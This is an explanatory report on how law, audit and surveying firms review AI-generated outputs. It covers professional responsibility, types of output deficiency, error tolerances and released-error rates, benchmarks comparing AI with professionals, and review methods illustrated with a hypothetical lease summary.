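# Reviewing AI Outputs in Professional Services: Performance Criteria and the Handling of Errors

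## What is reviewed, and who answers for it

Law, accounting, consulting and surveying firms now give clients work that AI systems have partly produced, such as contract summaries, draft letters, calculations and lists of legal citations. Each piece is an output, both before and after a person edits it. Reviewing outputs means checking them, by eye or with software, against the firm's rules for how much error it will accept, and then dealing with any errors found. Senior staff in these professions have always checked the work of juniors, but AI gives them far more to check and makes some kinds of mistake that juniors seldom make.

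Most of these outputs come from a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to generate new text in response to an instruction, or prompt. An AI agent is a system, usually built around one or more language models, that carries out a series of steps towards a goal and has some freedom to choose them. Both definitions follow *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, issued to audit firms in March 2026.

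### One lease summary, from draft to use

In a hypothetical example, a surveying firm produces 4,000 AI lease summaries a month. One summary covers a sixty-page lease under which a retailer rents a shop for ten years from 25 March 2023, at £180,000 a year. The tenant can leave early, on 24 March 2028, if it gives at least six months' written notice and hands the shop back empty.

An employee uploads the lease. Software splits it into numbered passages and sends them to a language model with a prompt the firm wrote in advance. The model returns a two-page draft summary with headings for rent, key dates, the right to leave early (the break right), service charge and repairs. A surveyor compares the draft with the lease, corrects it and decides whether the client can rely on it. The firm then releases the summary under its own name as part of a report.

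Some weeks later the retailer's property director, who has never opened the lease, copies the notice deadline from the summary into a calendar. Nobody is looking for mistakes by then. If the deadline is wrong and the retailer misses the real one, it owes another five years' rent, which is £900,000 before service charge, less whatever it can recover by subletting.

### Why the firm answers for it, and not the software

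A retailer that buys a lease summary from a surveyor is badly placed to judge it, because a company with the time and skill to check the summary against the lease would hardly need it. The retailer relies instead on the person who signed the report. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, writing for the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), illustrate this with a lease summary. An AI system can produce one quickly and still miss how an unusual break clause affects the client's position, and it takes no responsibility for the result. The surveyor's judgement turns the summary into advice, which is why a client pays for a named professional's opinion when it could run the model itself.

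*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out a standard that RICS members and firms have had to follow since 9 March 2026. It covers any AI output with a material impact on the service, such as a document summary that a surveyor relies on in a report. For each such output, a named, suitably qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise a written record of the assumptions made, any concerns about reliability and the reasons for them, whether anything could lessen those concerns, and a conclusion on whether the output can reasonably serve its purpose. The surveyor must also accept responsibility for the output's use.

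The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* states that the audit firm and the engagement partner (the individual who leads the audit) keep full responsibility for the audit's quality. Mondaq's *AI And In-house Legal Practice* reports that the Solicitors Regulation Authority warned solicitors in England and Wales, in a notice of 17 August 2026, that generative AI cannot absolve them of their obligations. CPA Ontario's *The Responsible Use of AI in Professional Practice* (2026) places accountability with the accountant. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Drafting an AI policy that actually works*, a risk consultant at the insurance broker Aon warns American firms that a client who receives wrong information will pursue the firm, not the tool.

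The rule is the same when an AI agent does the work, at least for accountants. In June 2026, five UK and Irish accountancy bodies opened a consultation on CCAB's *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Under the draft, an accountant may delegate a task to an agent but remains responsible for the outcome and must define the limits within which the agent works. CCAB followed roughly the same procedure when it wrote the statement. It used several AI tools to help with the writing, its ethics group and technical specialists from the member bodies then checked the text, and CCAB took responsibility for every word.

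These are professional rules, and a client who has lost money will also want to know who is legally liable. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, addresses that question in a statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the final version of July 2026, on which he advised as a member of the expert group. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot owe the retailer a duty or pay damages, and nobody can be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee's wrongs. The surveyor owes a duty to use AI with reasonable skill and care, as in any other part of the job, and an employer can be liable in the ordinary way if a member of staff uses the tool carelessly. SCL's *UKJT says English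 law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists ways a professional can fall short, including choosing an unsuitable tool, testing it inadequately, failing to verify what it produces, and failing to use AI where it has become standard practice. Because of that last failing, a firm cannot rule out liability by avoiding AI.

The software's developer may still bear part of the loss. Contracts between firm and supplier can allocate it, and RICS firms must ask a supplier in writing, before they buy, what liability it accepts. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. Strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, is unlikely to apply, because a purely software product probably does not count as goods under current law.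 If a surveyor has checked and signed a lease summary, the developer therefore matters mostly because the firm might recover money from it afterwards.

Few AI liability cases have reached the English courts, and the taskforce's statement does not bind them. In *AI and liability* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find the statement persuasive, and expects guidance such as the RICS standard to shape how they assess a professional's conduct. The barrister Matthew Lavy helped to draft the legal statement and sat on the RICS working group, so the two documents are not wholly independent.

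### Certification, review and monitoring

A surveyor has to accept responsibility for a summary even though the firm tries to make sure that the AI tool works. Firms do this through certification, which means testing and approving a tool for a stated use. The FRC treats certification as applying to a tool in the context of one use, so approval for summarising shop leases does not cover drafting notices. The firm examines the prompts, the sources of information and how the components fit together. It then tests outputs on ordinary documents, on unusual and varied ones, and on cases chosen to expose known weaknesses.

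Review checks whether a single output, such as a lease summary, is fit to send. Monitoring follows many outputs over time to find patterns of failure and changes in quality. Success at certification, monitoring or review is little evidence of success at the other two, though people often call all three "checking the AI". If certification was sound and the tool gets 99 summaries in 100 right, it still produces 40 wrong ones a month at the invented firm, and neither the certificate nor the monthly figures show which 40. A reviewer who reads one of them against its lease can find the mistake, but cannot tell from that one file whether the same mistake appears in the summary of every lease from the same landlord.

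Pullinger and Rowlands accept that a firm that produces many outputs generally need not examine and sign off each one. The firm must instead examine random samples at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for every output, including those nobody opened.

A firm has to rely more on certification when a tool's outputs get less review afterwards. The FRC illustrates this with two hypothetical audit tools. One summarises board minutes, which the auditor also reads. The other picks out high-risk contracts for testing, and nobody checks its classification contract by contract, so the firm has to rely on the certification results as evidence of how it performs in daily use. The firm can therefore tolerate more deficiencies in the minutes tool.

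Certification also goes out of date. A supplier may update the model, and the same prompt may then produce a different summary. Staff find new uses for a tool, and one approved for shop leases returns equally fluent output when somebody uploads a farm tenancy. The source material can also change, as when a landlord adopts a new standard lease or a batch arrives as poor scans with handwritten amendments. If staff write their own prompts, the firm cannot evaluate those prompts in advance.

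For these reasons the FRC suggests that firms consider recertifying a tool after a material update, a materially different use, a performance problem or a change in standards or policy, and after a set period even if none of these occurs. RICS firms must keep a register of their AI systems with each system's next review date. Mondaq reports that the Law Society's guidance for solicitors, updated in June 2026, also favours regular review of a supplier's security and data management over a single assessment at the start. Recertification narrows the gap between the tool the firm tested and the tool it now uses, but even a recertified tool can produce deficient outputs because of the limitations of language models.

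### Five ways for an output to be deficient

The FRC's audit guidance sorts the deficiencies of language-model outputs into five kinds, all of which also apply to a lease summary.

| Kind | What it means | In the summary of the shop lease |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Information that the model has fabricated | The tenant gets three rent-free months if it stays beyond the break date. The lease contains no such term. |
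| Omission | Information that belongs in the output is missing | The break right appears, but without the condition that the tenant hand the shop back empty. |
| Distortion | A misrepresentation of meaning, emphasis or implication | The lease requires the tenant to keep the shop in no worse condition than at the start. The summary has "in good repair", a heavier duty. |
| Faulty reasoning | An unsupported or illogical argument or conclusion | The break date and the notice period are right, but the summary puts the last day for notice at 24 December 2027. It is 24 September. |
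| Inconsistency | Information that conflicts with the rest of the output, or with earlier outputs, for no good reason | The rent is £180,000 on the first page and £108,000 in the table of payments. |

A careful reader could catch the last two without opening the lease. The two rents cannot both be right, though the summary does not show which is wrong. A reader who counts back six months from 24 March 2028 will see that the deadline is wrong, but can do so only because the draft also gives the dates the deadline is based on. A reader cannot catch an inconsistency with an earlier output without finding that output.

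The hallucination, the omission and the distortion all seem plausible because rent-free periods are common in leases, "in good repair" is a familiar phrase, and a break right without conditions is possible. The reviewer can find them only by checking against the lease. The omission is the hardest to find because there is no doubtful sentence to look up. A fixed list of headings helps with terms that every lease contains, such as rent, but does little for an unusual clause that nobody thought to list. In the FRC's board-minutes example, citations link each statement to its source, and the auditor also has to read the minutes. Citations alone would not reveal what the summary leaves out.

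The reliability of a comparison also depends on the source document. If the landlord and the retailer signed a deed last year that moved the break date, and nobody uploaded it, the summary can match the lease and still give the wrong break date. The FRC counts incomplete material like this as an input problem, separate from the model's performance.

A discrepancy is a difference between an output and a source, a check or the reviewer's own finding, before anyone has settled which is right. The reviewer may have misread a long clause or missed the deed. A discrepancy becomes an error once someone has established that the output is wrong. An error is major if it could change a decision or harm a client, and minor otherwise, regardless of the label in the table. Omitting the condition on the break right is a major error because the retailer could give notice in time and still lose the right.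 Omitting the landlord's company number would usually be minor.

### A sound output in the wrong use

An output can also do harm when nothing in it is wrong. The FRC calls this risk misuse and separates it from deficient output. Misuse happens when people misunderstand what an output covers, how certain it is, or how it fits into the wider work. In the FRC's example, a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises the parts it finds. An auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts, and so never looks for other obligations that belong in the accounts. The FRC also has a third category, for audit methods that breach auditing standards even when staff use a good output exactly as the method prescribes.

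The retailer could do much the same. Its summary covers rent, dates, the break right, service charge and repairs, as the firm intended, and every line is correct. The retailer's shopfitters see no restriction on alterations in it and take out a wall, which the lease forbids without the landlord's consent. Checking those five headings against the lease would not have prevented this, but a sentence on the first page about what the summary leaves out might have. If the firm had promised a summary of all the tenant's obligations, the same two pages would contain a major omission. Whether the output or its use was at fault depends on what the firm had specified beforehand that the summary must contain.

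## Deciding how much error is acceptable

Once a firm has specified what a lease summary must contain, it can decide how many summaries may fall short and how badly. It records the decision in a performance criterion, a written statement of what qualifies as an error, how staff count errors, and how many the firm accepts in a given use. The tolerance is the highest rate the firm accepts for a class of error.

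### Building a criterion

For its shop leases, the invented surveying firm might write this:

| Part of the criterion | Lease summaries |
|---|---|
| Unit | One complete summary |
| Major error | Any error that could change a decision or harm a client, such as a wrong break date or a missing condition on the break right |
| Minor error | Any other error, such as a missing company number |
| Tolerance for major errors | 1% of released summaries |
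| Tolerance for minor errors | 10% of released summaries |
| Who may change it | The head of the lease team may lower a tolerance. Only the director responsible for professional risk may raise one, in writing and with reasons. |

If all errors had the same tolerance, a wrong break date would count for no more than a missing company number. The last row is there because a team with a backlog has a reason to relax the figure.

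Whether an error is major or minor depends on how the output will be used. A mistake in the landlord's company name is minor in a summary that a tenant reads to find the rent, but major if somebody will copy the name into a formal notice. The definitions of major and minor therefore need examples from the actual work, though experts will still disagree.

In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study of AI work in 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took work by GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, that experts had ranked below a professional's, and asked other experts how bad it was. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The most common verdict was that the work was usable but weaker than the professional's. In 23% of the ratings, the second expert thought the model's work was better than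 the professional's.

With a finer scale, the firm also has to decide which levels are unacceptable. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) graded 8,956 contract clauses from four small, cheap models on five levels of legal risk. Few reached level 5, the worst, but about 59% fell in levels 3 and 4 and needed legal review, redrafting or correction. A firm that rejected only level 5 clauses would have accepted nearly all of them, while one that rejected everything from level 3 upwards would have accepted less than half. The models were too weak for these rates to show how better ones would perform, but a firm has to make the same choice with any model.

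### How the unit changes the rate

A firm can count errors by citation, by clause or by document, and the choice can make the same work look excellent or poor. Suppose 160 of the surveying firm's 4,000 monthly draft summaries (4%) contain a major error before review. If each summary has forty entries and each faulty one has a single wrong entry, 160 of 160,000 entries are wrong, so the tool is 99.9% accurate by entry and 96% accurate by summary. If the firm binds 25 summaries into each portfolio report and the errors fall at random, 64% of the reports contain at least one (1 − 0.96²⁵). Similarly, a litigation team could report that only 1% of its citations were invented when nearly one in five of its twenty-citation briefs contained an invented case.

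Results from the Legal Agent Benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for legal AI agents, show the same effect. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released the benchmark in May 2026. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task, in which an agent reviews the documents for a $458 million acquisition and drafts a memo for the deal team and board. The agent passes only if it meets all 57 marking criteria. Harvey reasons that a memo that catches eight of ten material risks is not 80% useful, because the two it misses could wreck the deal.

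Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an independent run of the benchmark on 120 unpublished tasks, gives both rates as of 19 November 2026. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.30% of the criteria but passed only 27.08% of the tasks. The gap is roughly the size one would expect, since an agent with an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria would meet all of them about 12% of the time, and tasks with fewer criteria would be easier to pass. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of criteria and passed 14.2% of tasks on a separate version of the test, which used different software and a different grader.

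Counting tasks passed instead of criteria met can change which model looks better. In the Vals results, the model Wonder Full met more of the criteria than Muse Ember (96.13% against 95.55%) but passed fewer tasks (23.33% against 25.00%).

A client relies on a whole document, so the error rate per document is usually the one to put in a criterion. The rate per entry is more useful to the people who repair the tool, because it shows where mistakes occur. If a firm copies Harvey's all-or-nothing rule without grading severity, it will treat minor and major errors alike. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that the marking schemes cover structure as well as facts, conclusions and citations. A badly organised memo can therefore fail in the same way as one that overlooks a risk, and the 73% of tasks that Gemini 4 Argon failed do not all contain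 a major error. A mistake in the marking scheme can also make a whole task impossible to pass. Vals reports that Harvey had to remove 17 criteria that had this effect because no agent could have met them.

### From drafts to released errors

The rate in the drafts is the raw error rate. The client bears the released error rate, the share of outputs that still contain an error when they leave the firm. If the detection rate is the share of errors that a reviewer or an automated check finds, then:

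**released error rate = raw error rate × (1 − detection rate)**

At the surveying firm, 4% of drafts contain a major error, and reviewers catch 75% of those drafts. The released error rate is 4% × 0.25, or 1%, which only just meets the tolerance. If each summary goes to a different client, forty clients a month receive one with a major error. Suppose the head of the lease team now lowers the tolerance to 0.5%.

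| | Raw error rate | Detection rate | Faulty drafts | Caught | Released | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4% | 75% | 160 | 120 | 40 | 1% |
| Better tool | 2% | 75% | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Better review | 4% | 87.5% | 160 | 140 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Some of each | 3% | 83.3% | 120 | 100 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Better tool, weaker review | 2% | 50% | 80 | 40 | 40 | 1% |

The firm must halve either the errors in the drafts or the share that reviewers miss, or improve both by less. Raising detection from 75% to 87.5% is a larger improvement than it may appear, because reviewers would have to find half of the errors they now miss. The last row shows the risk of treating the two rates as independent. If reviewers read less carefully because the better tool's drafts seldom contain errors, the firm can pay for the tool without delivering more accurate work to the client.

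The formula holds only if reviewers correct what they find and introduce no new errors. The unit here is a whole summary, so a faulty summary counts as "caught" only if the reviewer removes every major error in it. A reviewer who has a 75% chance of spotting each of two unrelated errors will find both only 56% of the time. Errors in summaries that nobody opens also count as missed. If reviewers read only half of the 4,000 summaries, the detection rate across all of them falls to 37.5%, and 100 faulty summaries go out each month.

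A firm can also use the formula in reverse to decide how accurate a tool must be before adopting it. The highest acceptable raw error rate is the tolerance for released errors divided by (1 − detection rate). With a 1% tolerance and 75% detection, a tool may get up to 4% of drafts wrong, compared with 1% if there is no review.

Reviewing a model's work can take more time than it saves. In *GDPval*, professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves, and experts needed 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled an expert who reviews one attempt and redoes the task if it is not good enough. Ignoring the few minutes the model takes, the expert saves time only if at least 27% of attempts are good enough (109 ÷ 404). GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, beat the professional's work 12.5% of the time, and using it this way was slower than working without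 it. GPT-5 beat the professional's work 39% of the time and made the expert 1.12 times as fast. The calculation understates the models' usefulness because it assumes a complete redo after anything short of a win, but it also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

### Why the tolerance depends on the use

The FRC advises audit firms to decide how many deficient outputs they will tolerate, and how serious the deficiencies can be, based on how auditors will use the outputs and how much human review will follow. Its guidance applies this advice to the two hypothetical tools already mentioned, one for board minutes and one for sales contracts.

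Software numbers the passages in the board minutes. A language model then summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all of them and combines the results, citing a passage for each statement. The model is instructed to include a matter if in doubt. While reading the minutes, the auditor studies the cited passages more closely where the summary is surprising or affects the risk assessment.

The firm does not require perfect accuracy before it certifies this tool. It uses the deficiencies found in early tests to decide how much review to require, and it considers that review when deciding how much error to accept. The FRC notes that the firm would tolerate less error if auditors did not have to read the minutes. A more elaborate system might have made reading them unnecessary, but the firm doubts that current models would be consistent enough.

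The contract tool extracts terms that can signal a risk of wrongly recorded revenue, such as refunds and contingent payments, and gives each contract a score. Auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. They also consider whether the selection as a whole fits what they know of the company, and the tool flags doubtful points for them. Because nobody checks the individual scores, most misclassified contracts have almost no chance of being detected.

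How reliably the tool must select contracts depends on how much assurance the firm needs about revenue, how much its other procedures provide, and how thoroughly auditors will test the selected contracts. No tool will extract and evaluate every term correctly, but the firm can compensate by lowering the score threshold, so that auditors test more contracts and fewer risky ones go untested.

The FRC also accepts a higher risk of deficient output if the AI procedure makes the audit as a whole less likely to go wrong than the alternatives would. A tool that reads 2,000 contracts and misjudges some may still find more of the risky ones than an auditor who uses experience to choose 30 to read.

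Only part of this reasoning applies to the surveying firm. If a surveyor uses the summaries only to decide which leases to read first, a 4% raw error rate with no review may be acceptable, because the surveyor will open the important leases anyway. The retailer's property director won't go on to read the leases. An audit aims at reasonable assurance about a whole set of accounts, so another procedure may make up for a contract that the tool missed, but no later step makes up for a wrong notice deadline once it is in the client's calendar.

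### Professional judgement or a stated number

The FRC doesn't give a number for the tolerance in either case. It leaves this to professional judgement, largely because tests of language-model outputs are often qualitative. A figure that suited the board minutes would be wrong for the contracts, and a percentage can't measure how misleading a summary's emphasis is. Firms might also treat a regulator's maximum as a target.

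Judgement is difficult to check when nobody has to express it in figures. In July 2025 the law firm Linklaters discussed an earlier FRC review of six audit firms' automated tools, some of which used AI. None of the six formally monitored the tools to quantify their effect on audit quality. One tracked a performance indicator, but it measured how many staff used the tools. A firm without such monitoring can say it is satisfied with a tool, but would struggle to show that the tool is no worse than it was last year.

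Smaller firms may find it harder than large ones to work out a sensible tolerance for error themselves. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Ian Pay, its head of data analytics and tech, points out that the guidance often refers to teams of technology and methodology specialists, which smaller firms do not have. They depend on suppliers for much of that expertise.

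A written figure also has legal consequences. If a client alleges that the firm tested a tool inadequately, the firm can show what the tests had to establish if it set its tolerance beforehand. But a retailer that has lost £900,000 might discover that the firm expected to release forty faulty summaries a month. The firm would then have to explain why 1% was reasonable, and it would need a better reason than that the tool happened to achieve 1%.

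On balance, the FRC is right not to publish one number for every audit, but that doesn't justify a firm having none of its own. A firm has to use judgement to set the figure, and other people can then check whether the firm has kept to it. Even in the contract case, auditors test the contracts that score above a set number. For qualities that are hard to count, such as emphasis, the FRC suggests structured criteria to make assessments more consistent.

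### Perfect, human or better than human

To defend a tolerance of 1%, a firm needs a standard to compare it with. One possible standard is no errors at all, which a client might reasonably expect of a two-page summary. However, Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the accountancy firm RSM UK, who sat on the working group that contributed to the FRC guidance, told ICAEW that no firm can guarantee the exact output it needs every time, because the possible inputs vary too much. Zero can still be a sensible tolerance for an error that is easy to check for, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. A single instance is then enough to start an investigation.

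Another standard is the work of a competent professional. English negligence law uses a version of it. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that AI does not lower this standard under the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* adds that what counts as reasonable skill and care changes over time.

The legal test concerns conduct, so it does not set an acceptable error rate. A careful surveyor can make a mistake without being negligent, and a firm with fewer errors than its rivals can still be negligent over one summary that it should have checked. A firm that wants to use human performance as its standard has to measure it, or it will only be guessing that the tool is as good as a person. Suppose it re-examines summaries that surveyors wrote before it adopted the tool and finds major errors in 2% of them. If 1% of the summaries it now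 releases had major errors, clients would be better off, and waiting for perfection would have kept them on the worse service.

Many people hold AI to a stricter standard than the law or past performance would suggest. Linklaters compares AI with driverless cars, which face higher safety expectations than human drivers even though they are generally safer. It also expects a lawyer who lets an AI-generated falsehood through to face worse sanctions than one who mixes up a citation without AI. Harsher sanctions are a practical reason for caution, but they do not show that an AI error harms the client more.

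A better argument for strictness is that a tool can repeat its mistakes on a larger scale than any individual could. A surveyor who misreads an unusual clause gets one or a few files wrong, but a tool that misreads a landlord's standard clause may get it wrong in every lease from that landlord, and all forty of a month's released errors could affect one client. This supports a separate limit on repeated errors more than it supports a lower overall tolerance, because forty unrelated mistakes and forty copies of one mistake produce the same 1% error rate.

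### AI and professionals on the same tasks

Early tests used a hypothetical professional as the standard. Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, from February 2025, had 50 hard questions in ten areas of practice, of the kind that would need a specialist lawyer two years after qualifying. Duncan's *Linklaters gives AI exam on English law* reports that each answer could earn five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. OpenAI's o1 came top with an average of 6.4 out of 10, but 20% of its answers were entirely or mostly wrong and 8% contained fictitious citations, which the average does not show. According to the Law Gazette, the firm concluded that nobody should use the tools for English legal advice without expert supervision, but that with it they could help with a first draft or a cross-check.

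Two months later the Australian firm Allens (2025) assessed seven models on 30 questions against the standard of a lawyer five years after admission. It rated a model's performance on a question as high quality if the model averaged at least 8 out of 10 over three attempts. The two best models by this measure each reached that level on six questions. The two firms' different standards show that "a competent lawyer" is a loose phrase, since three more years of experience makes a considerable difference at that stage of a career.

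A more direct method is to give lawyers and AI tools the same work and compare their scores. Vals AI did this in February 2025 with more than 500 samples. LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) notes that the lawyers did not know they were in a study. An AI product called Oliver scored higher than the lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about them. The lawyers did better at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, scoring 70.1% to Oliver's 55.2%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

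Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, published in October 2025, is the most useful comparison for a law firm. ChatGPT, three legal AI products and lawyers from a US firm answered about 200 questions on American law. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who had produced it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the authorities cited for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78% to 81%. The lawyers scored 71% on accuracy, according to a press release from Alexi, one of the vendors.

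The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, particularly where the answer depended on context or on weighing several sources. Fewer of their answers scored zero. Vals thinks the lawyers lost marks by writing briefly and leaving out points that were in the reference answers, which a client might not have minded. On average, the lawyers beat the AI products by 9 points on the questions they won and trailed by 31 on those they lost.

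The result is evidence that AI products had caught up with unaided lawyers on self-contained research questions by mid-2025, but it is weaker evidence about the profession or the market as a whole. The lawyers all came from one firm, and nobody could ask a follow-up question. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Vals has a commercial relationship with at least one of those that stayed. The percentages are also average marks, with credit for partly correct answers, so a firm cannot use them to calculate a raw error rate. An 80% accuracy score does not mean that 20% of answers contained a major error.

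*GDPval* covers far more kinds of work. Experienced professionals, including some who had worked at PwC and White & Case, supplied tasks from their own jobs. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They judged the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Any two experts agreed only 71% of the time, so the line between a win and a loss is unclear. The experts were also stating a preference, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models precise instructions and all the documents they needed. GPT-5 did worse in a further test that cut the instructions to less than half their length, and a client's real request may well be closer to the shorter version.

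Models have improved since those studies. Grupen and colleagues reported that the best model passed 7.1% of tasks on Harvey's benchmark in May 2026, and in November the best model passed 27.08%. Some of that rise may come from changes to the test, because Vals AI ran the November version with corrected tasks and modified software. Vals gives no score for lawyers on the same 120 tasks, so a firm cannot tell from these results whether one of its associates would pass more of them than the model.

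## How people review an output, and what they miss

The surveying firm meets its 1% tolerance only if its reviewers catch 75% of the faulty drafts. They would catch far fewer if they only read each summary to see whether it sounds right, because a wrong break date reads as smoothly as a correct one.

The FRC expects reviewers to be competent to spot the deficiencies a tool may produce. General audit and accounting knowledge is enough for some tools, while others need a specialist. For the board-minutes tool, the FRC suggests a member of the audit team who understands the company. In Accounting Today's *False info, real problems*, the consultant Donny Shimamoto considers using an unqualified reviewer a breach of the profession's ethical standards, and compares it to asking a tax partner to review an audit report. Reviewers also need to know how the tool tends to fail. If tests showed that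 the lease tool often drops the conditions on a break right, the surveyors should know this before they start.

### A review from start to finish

A good review starts before the reviewer opens the draft. The FRC suggests that auditors reviewing an AI-generated list of audit risks think of the risks they would expect and then compare the two lists. The surveyor could spend a few minutes with the shop lease and write down the break date, the notice period, the condition that the shop be empty, and the last day for notice, 24 September 2027. A surveyor who reads the draft first already has the draft's date in mind when reading the lease.

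The surveyor then traces each statement in the draft back to its source. A clause number in the summary shows where to look, but the surveyor still has to read the clause, and any definitions it depends on, to see whether it supports the statement. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars described a similar rule to Accounting Today. Its reviewers must confirm that a summary is faithful to the original and that references are correct and current, and they may not pass work on just because it sounds reasonable.

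To find omissions, the surveyor has to go through the lease and ask whether each clause belongs in the summary. This is slow for a sixty-page lease, but the list made at the start speeds up the work on the most important terms.

An omission from a draft is not always an error. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted hospital notes that found six omissions and one fabrication. When six doctors wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time, which suggests that most of those items were unimportant. The firm's performance criterion should define in advance which omissions count as errors.

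Reviewers need to test figures separately. Ghani, an accounting manager writing in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, gives an example from a report that EY Canada recalled in May 2026. The executive summary put the world market for loyalty points at more than US$200 billion, with 30% to 50% of it unused. Later pages put the unused points alone at more than US$200 billion. A reviewer could have caught this contradiction by multiplying two numbers, without knowing anything about loyalty schemes.

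Units deserve the same attention. Accounting Today's *Humans* describes a medical organisation whose AI purchasing system confused 20 boxes of gloves with 20 cases, until a manual review caught the mistake. In a lease summary, a service charge of £210,000 on a shop let at £180,000 might be right, but it is unusual enough to justify checking the clause in the lease.

Finally, the surveyor compares the summary with the rest of the client's file. If the latest rent demand differs from the rent in the lease, there may be a later deed that nobody uploaded. Forvis Mazars requires this comparison too, and asks reviewers to consider whether the conclusions are appropriate and the assumptions clearly stated.

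### The written reliability decision

The review ends with the written reliability decision that Pullinger and Rowlands require. For the shop lease, it might look like this:

| What the standard requires | Possible entry for the shop lease |
|---|---|
| Relevant assumptions | The uploaded lease is complete, and no later deed has changed it. |
| Key areas of concern, including the underlying data | The conditions on the break right. The legibility of the repairs schedule. |
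| The reason for each concern | The tool has dropped break conditions before. The schedule is a poor scan with handwritten changes. |
| Whether anything could lessen each concern | A surveyor has read the break clause in full. The client has been asked for a clean copy of the schedule and any later deeds. |
| Effect on overall reliability, and a conclusion | The summary can reasonably be used to report rent, dates and the break right. The section on repairs cannot be relied on until the clean copy arrives. |
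| A named, suitably qualified surveyor who accepts responsibility | The surveyor's name and qualification |

If the surveyor decides that an output cannot reasonably serve its purpose, the firm must tell the client in writing and give its reasoning or a summary of it. A client can also ask for written information about the firm's reliability decisions. The record therefore has readers outside the firm, who would learn little from an entry such as "output checked, no concerns".

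Written decisions on all 4,000 summaries would take 667 hours a month at ten minutes each. The standard generally exempts high-volume work, so the firm could limit written decisions to the summaries in its random samples and any lease that a surveyor has flagged as unusual.

A firm can also have a record of a review that wasn't done properly. The American accounting firm Armanino told Accounting Today that in its workflow for technical memos, a senior must tick a box confirming that they have reviewed the work and agree with its conclusions before the next step can begin. This establishes who is responsible, but a hurried senior can tick the box without opening a source. The record would be stronger if reviewers had to enter something they could learn only from the source, such as the wording of the break condition.

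### Control points for AI agents

An agent may take many steps before it produces anything a client will see. For example, an agent managing a firm's break notices might read the lease, calculate the deadline, draft the notice and email it to the landlord. A surveyor who reviews only the finished notice may have to undo all of that work, and the review comes too late if the agent has already emailed the notice.

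A control point is a stage at which the agent stops until a person has checked its work or authorised the next step. The FRC gives three possible triggers: an intermediate output is ready, the agent is about to take a certain kind of action, or a set amount of time or activity has passed. The break-notice agent could use all three. It would stop once it had extracted the dates, because every later step depends on them, and again before it sent the email. On a longer job it would also stop at intervals so that a surveyor could check its work against the original instruction. The FRC warns that an agent can lose track of its goal when the system repeatedly compresses the record of its work to fit the model's limited working space.

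The FRC's hypothetical contract tool is more flexible, referring the decision to an auditor whenever it is uncertain whether to extract a term or how to assess it. This directs the auditor's time to doubtful cases, but the tool will not refer errors it makes with high confidence. The hypothetical firm therefore includes some deliberately ambiguous contracts in its certification tests to see whether the tool refers them to a person.

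A control point helps only if the reviewer makes a good decision there. The FRC notes that an auditor who does not understand the task, lacks the technical knowledge or shows automation bias can send the agent in the wrong direction. Too many control points may make poor decisions more likely, since a surveyor who has approved the last fifty steps without finding a problem is unlikely to read the next one closely.

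### How much AI work people check

Surveys suggest that many people use AI output without checking all of it. According to Accounting Today, a McKinsey survey found that only 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its content before use. A similar share said that employees checked 20% of it or less. In a survey of American workers by the careers company Resume Now, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey*, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally checked AI output.

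People are more confident in AI outputs than in their own ability to spot errors in them. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* cites a survey by the accounting firm EisnerAmper in which about 81% of respondents were very or somewhat confident in the outputs, but only 10.3% were fully confident that they could spot errors. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports that 26% of executives in another survey said AI errors had reached a board or an outside audience.

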